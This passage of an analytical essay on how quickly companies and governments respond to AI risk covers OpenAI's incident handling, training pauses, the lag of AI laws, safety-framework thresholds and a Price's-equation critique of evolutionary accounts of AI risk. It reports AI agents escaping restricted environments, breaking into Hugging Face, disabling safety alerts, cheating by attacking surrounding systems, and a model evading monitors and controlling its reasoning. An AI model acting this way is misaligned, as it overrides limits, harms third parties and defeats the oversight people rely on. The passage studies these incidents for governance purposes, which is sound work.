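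Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but the halt took two hours. That is four times the limit OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts, although it isn't clear whether this alert was in that category. The delay matters because agents act quickly. Investigators at Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents over roughly five days in July, or about two and a half per minute. At that rate, agents could take more than 70 actions in the permitted 30 minutes and nearly 300 in two hours. Organisations can learn from one incident and write a better rule for the next, but during an incident the rule has to work without waiting for people. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

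OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. In March's terms this was exploration, because the company was looking for failures that hadn't happened yet.

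OpenAI's response lag was at least 128 days, counting from the first disallowed internet access on 26 May to the restart on 1 October. That is slightly more than one doubling at the recent rate. The lag may be longer, because nobody outside the company has confirmed that the safeguards work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI models under control, had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

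Events since then suggest that OpenAI is better at finding problems than at preventing them. In October it disclosed that agents had interfered with an internal monitoring system, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). It has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A rising count can mean that agents misbehave more often or that companies look harder, and OpenAI is looking harder. In September, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a standing procedure for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and the company published six reports with it. But California alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 loss-of-control incidents public by mid-November, while telling investigators there had been more than 80.

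Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new issues emerge. A pause gives staff time to repair safeguards, but the models will keep improving once they are restarted. OpenAI may therefore have to pause several times a year, which is tolerable only if each failure that triggers a pause does limited damage.

### How long laws take

The next table shows the time from each main AI law's introduction to the date it could affect companies. For Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, and California's lawsuit, the table counts from the Hugging Face break-in instead.

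| Interval | Days | Doublings, at four months each | Doublings, at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in to California's lawsuit (11 July to 16 November 2026) | 128 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| California's SB 53, introduction to effect (7 January 2025 to 1 January 2026) | 359 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Hugging Face break-in to the first audits in Illinois (2028) | at least 539 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| New York's RAISE Act, introduction to effect (March 2025 to 1 January 2027) | about 660 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
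| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models (21 April 2021 to 2 August 2026) | 1,929 | 15.8 | 9.1 |

The seven-month column is more realistic for the EU, because most of those years came before progress sped up. It still gives nine doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about 500.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they were able to respond to a new technology within a bill they were already debating. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Much of this remaining delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire staff.

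California's SB 53 took less than a year to become law, but it followed a failed bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question, and their work influenced SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. Counting from the first bill, the process took 694 days, or 5.7 doublings at four months each. The failed bill still helped, because supporters and opponents had already worked out much of what they disagreed about.

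These lead times don't quite measure how quickly governments respond to incidents, because none of these laws began as a response to the 2026 break-ins. It is too early to know how quickly those break-ins will lead to new laws. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Laws also influence companies before they take effect. For example, Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in advance.

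A law already in force can work much faster if its terms cover what happened. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare breach wouldn't have qualified on that ground. The law also provides for annual recommendations on updating which models and developers it covers, but at recent rates models' time horizons double three times a year.

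California sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are much older than frontier AI. The state took 128 days to sue, about as long as OpenAI took to get from the first sign to its October restart. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that the attorney general was already examining both OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Broad laws let a government act without predicting a technology in detail, though companies can't easily tell in advance what such laws require. Even after a lawsuit is filed, a judge may take years to order any changes.

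Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If OpenAI had had 15 days to report the Medicare breach after recording it on 12 August, the government would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a 72-hour limit, as in New York's law, it would have known 26 days earlier. But most of the delay came before OpenAI found the breach, and neither limit would have shortened that part. A duty to monitor agents would have addressed it.

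### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Industries can sometimes build a safety institution within months. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. By December, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams of experienced engineers inspect each plant, grade it and report to the company's chief executive. INPO also circulates lessons from incidents at one plant to all the others.

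The industry had missed an earlier chance to learn. In September 1977, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made a similar mistake. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote a memo warning that this could lead to serious damage. The warning still hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island when their accident happened, eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident. As at OpenAI, somebody knew about the danger, but the people who needed the information didn't get it.

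Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each had a strong reason to care how the others ran their reactors. AI developers share some of this risk, since a bad enough incident could bring strict rules for all of them. But so far a company whose agents misbehave has suffered more than its rivals, and OpenAI's complaint about being singled out fits this pattern. A competitor may even benefit when another company pauses.

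Most nuclear utilities in 1979 were also regional monopolies. A utility in Ohio could explain its mistakes to one in Georgia without losing customers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard details of how they train their models. The utilities also took INPO seriously because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant and insurers covered only INPO members. The White House accord came only 80 days after the Hugging Face break-in, while the utilities took much longer to found INPO. But the accord is voluntary, and its signatories created no common body to inspect them all.

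Another difference, and the most important one for the timescale objection, is that reactors of the same design run for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. A lesson from 1979 still applied to reactors in 1999, but a new AI model may get around safeguards that worked on the old one. General lessons, such as who should have the authority to stop a test, will probably stay useful longer than a particular patch.

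INPO was founded quickly but took years to become effective. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed. In March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a severe assessment of its management, and senior executives left. By then eight years had passed since Three Mile Island, enough time for 24 doublings at four months each. An AI industry body might gain authority sooner, but it would need a similar source of pressure on companies that ignored it.

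### Incidents that teach nothing

Three Mile Island was a good accident to learn from because it drew wide attention and hurt almost nobody. The Hugging Face break-in was similar. Hugging Face detected it, investigators could reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions, and both companies kept operating.

The Medicare breach was less obvious. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed it might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. Other AI harms could be even harder to trace. Someone who used a stolen model to plan a biological attack would leave no record with the developer. Gradual disempowerment might not produce an incident, since each decision to hand work to AI could look like ordinary business.

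People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident they do notice. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers what an airline should conclude when two of its planes nearly collide. The event shows that a collision could easily happen, but also that the pilots managed to avoid one. An organisation that emphasises the second point becomes more confident with every narrow escape. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake by letting the test continue on 27 June, when the suspicious activity had not yet harmed anyone.

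When a hazard gives clear and survivable warnings, a company can plausibly learn from them within a doubling or so, and a government using existing law may be almost as fast. A new statute takes three to sixteen doublings at the recent rate, so waiting for an incident before drafting one works only if the hazard develops slowly. Neither kind of learning helps with the existential risks Bostrom described.

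## Can governments and developers act before the harm, or slow AI down?

A government that can't safely wait for an incident has to act on a danger nobody has experienced yet. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell which of its effects will matter. Once they can tell, so many jobs and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission from the early days of motoring thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

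Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, describes a related difficulty called the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that many laws are written as if a technology will stay as it is, while legislatures, regulators and courts are getting slower at updating them. Passing laws fast enough would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators might still ban the wrong thing. Even with perfect forecasts, a bill could spend five years in committee.

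Anticipatory governance is meant to help with both. The political scientist David Guston describes it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies while people still can. It combines foresight, public engagement and integration. Foresight means thinking through several plausible futures instead of relying on one. Engagement means asking the public what they want from a technology before its form is settled. Integration means having social scientists work with engineers, so that questions about harm can influence a design while it is still easy to change.

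Guston thinks of this as exercising a capacity, which doesn't require accurate prediction. Someone who lifts weights will find it easier to carry a child out of a burning house, even if she never expected a fire. AI companies have put more effort into foresight than into public engagement. Their embedded evaluators resemble what Guston calls integration in some ways, but they mostly check models that engineers have already designed.

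### Deciding on the response in advance

Frontier safety frameworks rely on what Holden Karnofsky calls if-then commitments (*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, 2024). A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't. The developer can make this promise without knowing when the ability will appear, and can make it early, when no product depends on breaking it. It takes on most of the burden only if the danger turns out to be real.

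The trigger still has to come early enough. Suppose that safeguards take *L* months to build, the company tests its models every *i* months, and the relevant capability doubles every *d* months. The trigger should then be at least

(*L* + *i*) / *d*

doublings below the dangerous level. If safeguards take a year and tests happen every three months, a company that expects a doubling every seven months needs a margin of 2.1 doublings. If progress speeds up to one doubling every four months, the same margin lasts less than nine months, and the safeguards are more than six months late.

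A promise to halt can make up for this forecasting mistake. If the safeguards are six months late, the company delays the model by six months, so it loses time but doesn't expose the public. Without the halt, the public's protection depends on the forecast being right. But promises of long halts are the ones competition is most likely to erode, and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026.

Some triggers would come too late even with a good forecast. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, about three generations would have gone by before anyone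 could confirm that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI had to act on one of its commitments in the summer of 2026, while developing GPT-6 Astra. Under the 2025 framework, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it needed safeguards during development as well as before release.

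The table combines the announcements in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview* (all 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | 27 |
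| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | 16 |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | 6 |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | 2 |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities | 0 |

Customers began to get Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it might be Critical, and two days after the company confirmed it. Even on 1 September, OpenAI declined to give a specific release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

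The commitment led OpenAI to tighten security 25 days before it was sure of the result, and to begin monitoring all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But it never halted all development of Astra, because work that met the new security rules could continue. By the time it designated the model as Critical, it had decided that the safeguards were good enough.

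The effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the two-week training pause followed the break-in, which didn't involve Astra. The clearest effect of the threshold is the pause in Astra work on 7 August, because OpenAI linked that pause directly to the new test results.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do this in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did.

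However, OpenAI reported on the day of the release that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misconduct. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote, and it sometimes succeeded when researchers told it to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks. Those monitors were OpenAI's second line of defence if the model misbehaved.

OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of these tests and decided what counted as sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations under the framework, but the company's leaders can reject them. If-then commitments would be more convincing if an outsider made at least one of these decisions, especially when a release is only days away.

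### Moving the threshold

A company can also rewrite a threshold as its models approach it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It said on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

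Earlier changes went in both directions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if they brought the risk to "high" or below. The 2025 version replaced these limits with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which gives managers more discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises vague wording of this kind, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, complains that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough.

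OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. In 2023 it had defined a Critical level for this too, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, replies that society couldn't deal with persuasion at the Critical level even with advance notice, and that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

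But the Critical level for cybersecurity became easier to reach. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", whereas the 2025 definition required this only in many well-protected critical systems. Under both definitions, a model could instead qualify through new strategies of attack. OpenAI's published evidence about Astra included new attacks on a browser and an operating system, which is far less than all software, so the change probably made it easier to designate Astra as Critical.

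Banning changes to thresholds would be a mistake, because people learn more about a danger as it approaches. Limiting who can weaken a threshold, and when, would be better. For example, a company could promise that any weaker rule will take effect only after six months' notice and with the consent of an outside body, while stricter rules take effect at once. The company could not then relax a safeguard in the few weeks between a worrying test result and a release.

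### How good is the foresight?

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks a year later. The forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of a set of competition maths problems, but it solved 50.3 per cent. He reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that progress fell short of their expectations on only one benchmark, which measured a safety property, the ability of image classifiers to resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

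The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern. In a tournament it held in 2022, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress.

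Models can also reach a threshold soon after it seems remote. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical cyber threshold as sounding "extremely high". OpenAI designated a model as Critical less than seventeen months after publishing the framework. It had released its first model rated High only that February, about seven months earlier.

A planner can partly correct for forecasting errors that usually go in the same direction. If earlier forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, she can set triggers at lower capability levels and start building safeguards sooner. This correction could be too large for hazards that depend on deployment, because a forecaster who underestimates benchmark scores may still overestimate how quickly firms adopt AI. For those hazards, a forecaster's record on adoption matters more than their record on benchmarks.

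Developers can also fail to foresee a harm because nobody thinks of the right question. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk it hadn't yet identified. The company did foresee that a model might escape its restricted environment, and mentioned this danger in its 2025 framework. But it didn't monitor all the work in which this could happen.

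The models that broke into Hugging Face hadn't reached the Critical level. The damage came from how OpenAI ran and supervised them, so a threshold based only on ability would not have flagged it. This could be an argument for testing how models behave under pressure, as OpenAI later did with Astra.

Other dangers are familiar but hard to define a trigger for. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable, among other conditions, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual disempowerment might never cause harm on that scale on any single day. A government could still set triggers for gradual disempowerment, such as the share of court rulings that judges issue without reading the case themselves, but it would first have to decide how much delegation is too much. Guston wants public engagement in decisions of this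 kind.

General capacities help with dangers that no trigger was designed to catch. OpenAI could find past breaches by its agents because it had kept records of what the agents did. Nobody needed to foresee the Medicare breach to see the value of such records, or of giving someone the authority to stop a test.

### Slowing AI down

Collingridge thought people should choose technologies they can correct easily, and develop them in small enough steps to learn from each one. For AI, that could mean slowing progress until institutions can keep up. The phrase "pacing the frontier" appears in the title of a July 2026 letter, and Dario Amodei's September essay is titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

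In a June essay, Amodei called for collective action to close the gap between AI progress and policy, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models at the same time. His September essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since it can't carry out the other two steps alone.

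AI wouldn't need to slow to the pace of institutions for them to respond in time. In the earlier invented example, a hazard gives five doublings of warning and a response takes two years. The table shows how much extra time the response would need, and how fast AI could progress relative to its normal pace if developers spread the slowdown evenly over the two years.

| Doubling time without a slowdown | Warning | Extra time needed | Pace that would provide it |
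|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | None | 100% |
| 4 months | 20 months | 4 months | 83% |
| 89 days | 14.6 months | 9.4 months | 61% |
| 2 months | 10 months | 14 months | 42% |

At the recent rate of about four months per doubling, a four-month pause or a slowdown of about a sixth would be enough. If AI-led research doubled the pace again, developers would have to pause for more than a year. A slowdown is therefore much less demanding if it begins before progress speeds up.

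The table assumes that a pause stops all progress towards the hazard and that AI doesn't catch up afterwards. But during a pause in training, companies may keep buying chips and finding better methods, then use them all at once when training restarts. Limits on chips or total computing power would reduce this problem but be harder to negotiate. The extra time helps only if people use it to build the safeguards.

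Companies have already slowed down for short periods, as OpenAI did when it paused after its incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to any security incident. Six weeks is just over a third of the four months in the table. Anthropic's decision is evidence that a leading developer will accept a modest delay without an agreement, though one company's delay does little if its rivals continue.

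### Proposals for a common limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, starting with their ability to monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. This would extend if-then commitments from one company to the whole industry, so a careful developer would not fall behind a careless one.

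A common limit needs a common measure. OpenAI proposes perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text in the test, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A better model has lower perplexity. If a model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as if there were always eight equally likely continuations.

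OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures a week earlier. According to InfoCom, he acknowledges that different companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. So a company could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because the company calculated them on its own internal code. Perplexity might still help people notice a big advance early, but a limit based on it alone would be easy to get round.

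OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's Amodei presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier AI. Both companies now say they want common rules, but a law would need political support that neither can provide.

### Governments refuse, and keep talking

US President Donald Trump has resisted measures that could slow AI down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but he also said that people had to be careful with the technology.

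Others in the United States want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress quoted by VOA, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that humanity could keep control of systems a thousand times more capable than people. In the weighted-vote model, several AI executives have moved towards restrictions, but the bloc with the power to decide has not done so.

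Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a new dialogue on AI, which would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the same arrangements but use different names for the technology. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

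On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen summit he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of these arrangements limits the pace of AI. The incident channel could still protect people by shortening the response lag, because a warning from one country could reach the other before the same failure happened there. It would also give officials practice in sharing sensitive information, which they would need for any later agreement on pace.

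### Starting without everyone

Slowing AI down is meant to give safer practices time to spread. But an agreement to slow down is itself a cooperative practice that has to spread before the dangerous capabilities arrive, so the timescale objection applies to it too. If each agreement needed an earlier one to give it time to spread, people could never begin.

Governments and developers can escape this regress if the first agreement is much easier to reach than the reforms it makes time for. An agreement among six companies to delay their largest training runs for three months requires fewer decisions than setting up a new international inspectorate, and it would give negotiators time to arrange something longer. Three months might still be too short, since the signatories of the White House accord hadn't settled its minimum standards after two months.

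The Montreal Protocol began without every country on board. Countries signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered had ratified it. This threshold meant that no country had to act alone and a few reluctant ones couldn't block the rest. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members could also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, without asking every country to ratify the change.

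Fifteen months is nearly four doublings at the recent rate, so AI developers would need something faster. They could use conditional promises. Suppose two of six companies will slow down if at least three do, including themselves, and two more will if at least four do. The fifth will slow down only if all six do, and the sixth refuses. Nobody starts if each company waits for the others to slow down, but the first four can begin together if they sign promises that take effect once their conditions are met.

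Each of those four companies needs to know that the others are keeping their word. OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help. Someone with access like METR's at Anthropic could confirm that a company had stopped a training run without revealing how the model works, but they would need permission to tell the other companies. Governments might also have to approve the arrangement, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break competition law.

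The companies outside the agreement limit how long a pause can last. If the four are six months ahead of the other two, they can pause for four months and still be in front. At the recent rate of progress, that would be enough for the hazard in the table. A 14-month pause would lose them their lead unless the other two joined voluntarily or governments restricted them, for example by controlling the supply of chips.

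## Do the replies give up the evolutionary explanation?

When companies sign conditional promises to slow down, they are negotiating a contract, which can be explained without mentioning evolution. Much of the speed in the other replies also comes from deliberate decisions. OpenAI rewrote its rules 37 days after it identified its agents as the Hugging Face intruders. Its managers decided to do this, and no company had to fail or lose its customers first.

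Anyone who uses these replies to defend cultural-evolution accounts of AI risk therefore faces a dilemma. If "evolution" means selection among competing variants, the processes the replies describe are fast because they rely on something other than selection. If it means any change in socially learned information, including a vote in parliament or a memo from a chief executive, those processes count as evolution, but so does every other decision. The theory may then explain nothing that ordinary policy analysis doesn't.

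Researchers haven't settled on one sense of "cultural evolution". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* reports few signs of consensus even on what evolves.

### Are AI developers a Darwinian population?

The narrow sense refers to Lewontin's three conditions: variation, resemblance between successive generations, and differences in how fast variants multiply. Hendrycks applied these conditions to AI systems.

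Boudry and Friederich point out that these conditions don't specify where the differences come from or who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, although the breeder knows exactly what she wants. So even the narrow sense allows for human choice, as long as people choose among members that differ. It excludes changes that a member makes to itself.

AI developers meet the conditions only loosely. They differ, as Stelling and colleagues' grades for their safety frameworks showed, and some grow faster than others. But they rarely have offspring. Although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, most developers did not split off from an earlier one, and mostly the same companies continue from year to year.

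The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population is more Darwinian if its members copy themselves accurately, if small changes in a member make small differences to its success, and if success depends on the member's own features rather than luck. A large population of beetles ranks high on all three. Boudry and Friederich call empires a marginal case because some grow at the expense of others without clearly reproducing.

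A slightly longer safety test might make no difference to an AI company or might make it lose its largest contract, and much of the company's growth depends on whether it happened to get computer chips. Natural selection is therefore a poor model of how AI companies change, as it is for empires, though it may still explain part of the change.

### Separating selection from decisions

Price's equation can measure that part. Its short form, which has only a covariance, assumes that everyone copies faithfully. The full form drops this assumption:

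Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the strength of a company's safety practices, *w* is the factor by which the company grows, and a bar means the average. The first term is selection, which is negative if careful companies grow more slowly than careless ones. The second is the average change companies make to their own practices, with fast-growing companies counting for more.

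Suppose that four developers start out equal in size, and that an inspector scores their safety practices from 0 to 10. (The numbers are invented.)

| Developer | Safety strength | Growth factor | Share of the industry after growth | Strength after each adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.8 | 20% | 9 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 22.5% | 7 |
| C | 4 | 1.1 | 27.5% | 5 |
| D | 2 | 1.2 | 30% | 3 |

The industry's average strength starts at 5. Growth alone gives the careless companies a larger share of the industry and lowers the average to 4.65, so selection contributes −0.35. If each company then raises its strength by 1, these decisions contribute +1.00 and the average ends at 5.65, a net gain of 0.65.

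How much decisions contribute depends on which companies improve. Decisions would contribute 0.85 if only A and B improved by 2 points each, and 1.15 if only C and D did, because C and D now do a larger share of the work.

Unlike decisions, selection also needs differences to act on. If all four companies had started at 5, their growth rates would not have affected the average, but adding a point to each would still have raised it by 1. This is why governments can agree on a rule for the whole planet even though, as Waring and colleagues observe, there are no rival planets for selection to act on.

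In the narrow sense, then, most of the improvement in the example isn't evolution. *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* calls a theory "transformational" if it holds that a population changes because every member goes through the same change, and it describes all theories before Darwin's as transformational. Four companies that each add a point fit that pattern exactly.

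Richerson and colleagues wouldn't accept that only the first term counts, since they regard choice and invention as evolutionary forces too. But they think it's important to distinguish these from blind forces, and they criticise Waring and colleagues' framework of selection at several levels for giving too little emphasis to the difference between what people choose and what just happens to them. This sense of evolution is broad, but it still has content because it includes that distinction. However, we can't predict which choices people will make from the distinction alone.

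### What the equation can't show

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, agrees with critics who call Price's equation a tautology. The equation can only divide up a change that has already been measured, so it can't predict the next one. Nettle values it because people tend to assume that a steady trend must be due to selection, and the equation lets them check.

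He demonstrates this with simulated singers. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 people learn to sing, each from five members of the previous generation, and the songs become steadily simpler. In one version, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget the difficult passages. In a third, they prefer virtuosos with complicated songs but forget so much that the songs become simpler despite selection for complexity. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical.

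An industry's safety practices could weaken in the same three ways. Suppose customers reward caution, so that the growth factors in the table are reversed, from 1.2 for the most careful company to 0.8 for the least. Selection then raises the average by 0.35, but if every company also weakens its practices by a point, the average falls by 0.65. An observer who saw only the average might conclude that the market favored less careful companies.

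Even a correct division between the two terms doesn't show what caused the change. If developer A grew slowly because its chip supplier failed to deliver, the equation still counts this as selection against safety. The second term is just as ambiguous. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to online communities, labels everything in that term "stochastic", meaning random. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses it for changes that people make in a consistent direction. The second reading is clearly better for AI companies, because a board that votes for a new rule does so deliberately.

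Competition can also work through the second term. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because of what it expected its rivals to do, but the entire change counts as a decision in the equation. Much of the erosion of safety practices so far has happened this way, inside companies that are still in business.

Using the narrow sense of evolution to dismiss the replies also weakens evolutionary accounts of AI risk. If managers' decisions don't count as evolution when they strengthen safety, they don't count when they weaken it either, and these accounts lose much of what they were meant to explain. An objector can consistently accept this, but would then be rejecting the evolutionary account of the risk along with the proposed solutions, and the objection would no longer be that evolution is too slow.

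### Selection carried out in thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell would have questioned whether decisions are an alternative to selection. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued that all new knowledge comes from producing variants without knowing in advance which will work, and then keeping those that do. He thought this was true even of foresight, because a planner who rejects a bad option without acting on it has still tried it in thought. Someone who wants to get a sofa through a doorway can picture it on its side, then on its end, before lifting anything. They select among these positions using a mental picture of the doorway instead of the real one, and that picture is reliable because of their earlier experience with doorways.

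Price's equation can express this idea. Suppose developer A raised its strength from 8 to 9 by considering four draft policies with strengths of 6, 7, 9 and 10, which average 8. The board adopts the draft with a strength of 9 and rejects the others. The adopted draft then has a growth factor of 4 and the others have 0, so the average factor is 1. The covariance between growth factor and strength is (4 × 9)/4 − 8, or +1. A's improvement is therefore entirely selection if we count drafts, even though it is entirely a decision if we count companies.

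Whether a change is selection therefore depends partly on which population we look at. This weakens the dilemma, because a quick decision may be selection among things that are replaced quickly. For example, a board can discard three drafts in an afternoon, even though selection among companies is much slower because three of them might take decades to fail.

But if Campbell's view treats every case of competent planning as hidden trial and error, no observation could count against it. For example, an engineer who calculates a wing's lift from a formula may never consider a wing that doesn't work. Campbell could reply that the formula survived when earlier ones failed, which is true but explains nothing about this particular wing.

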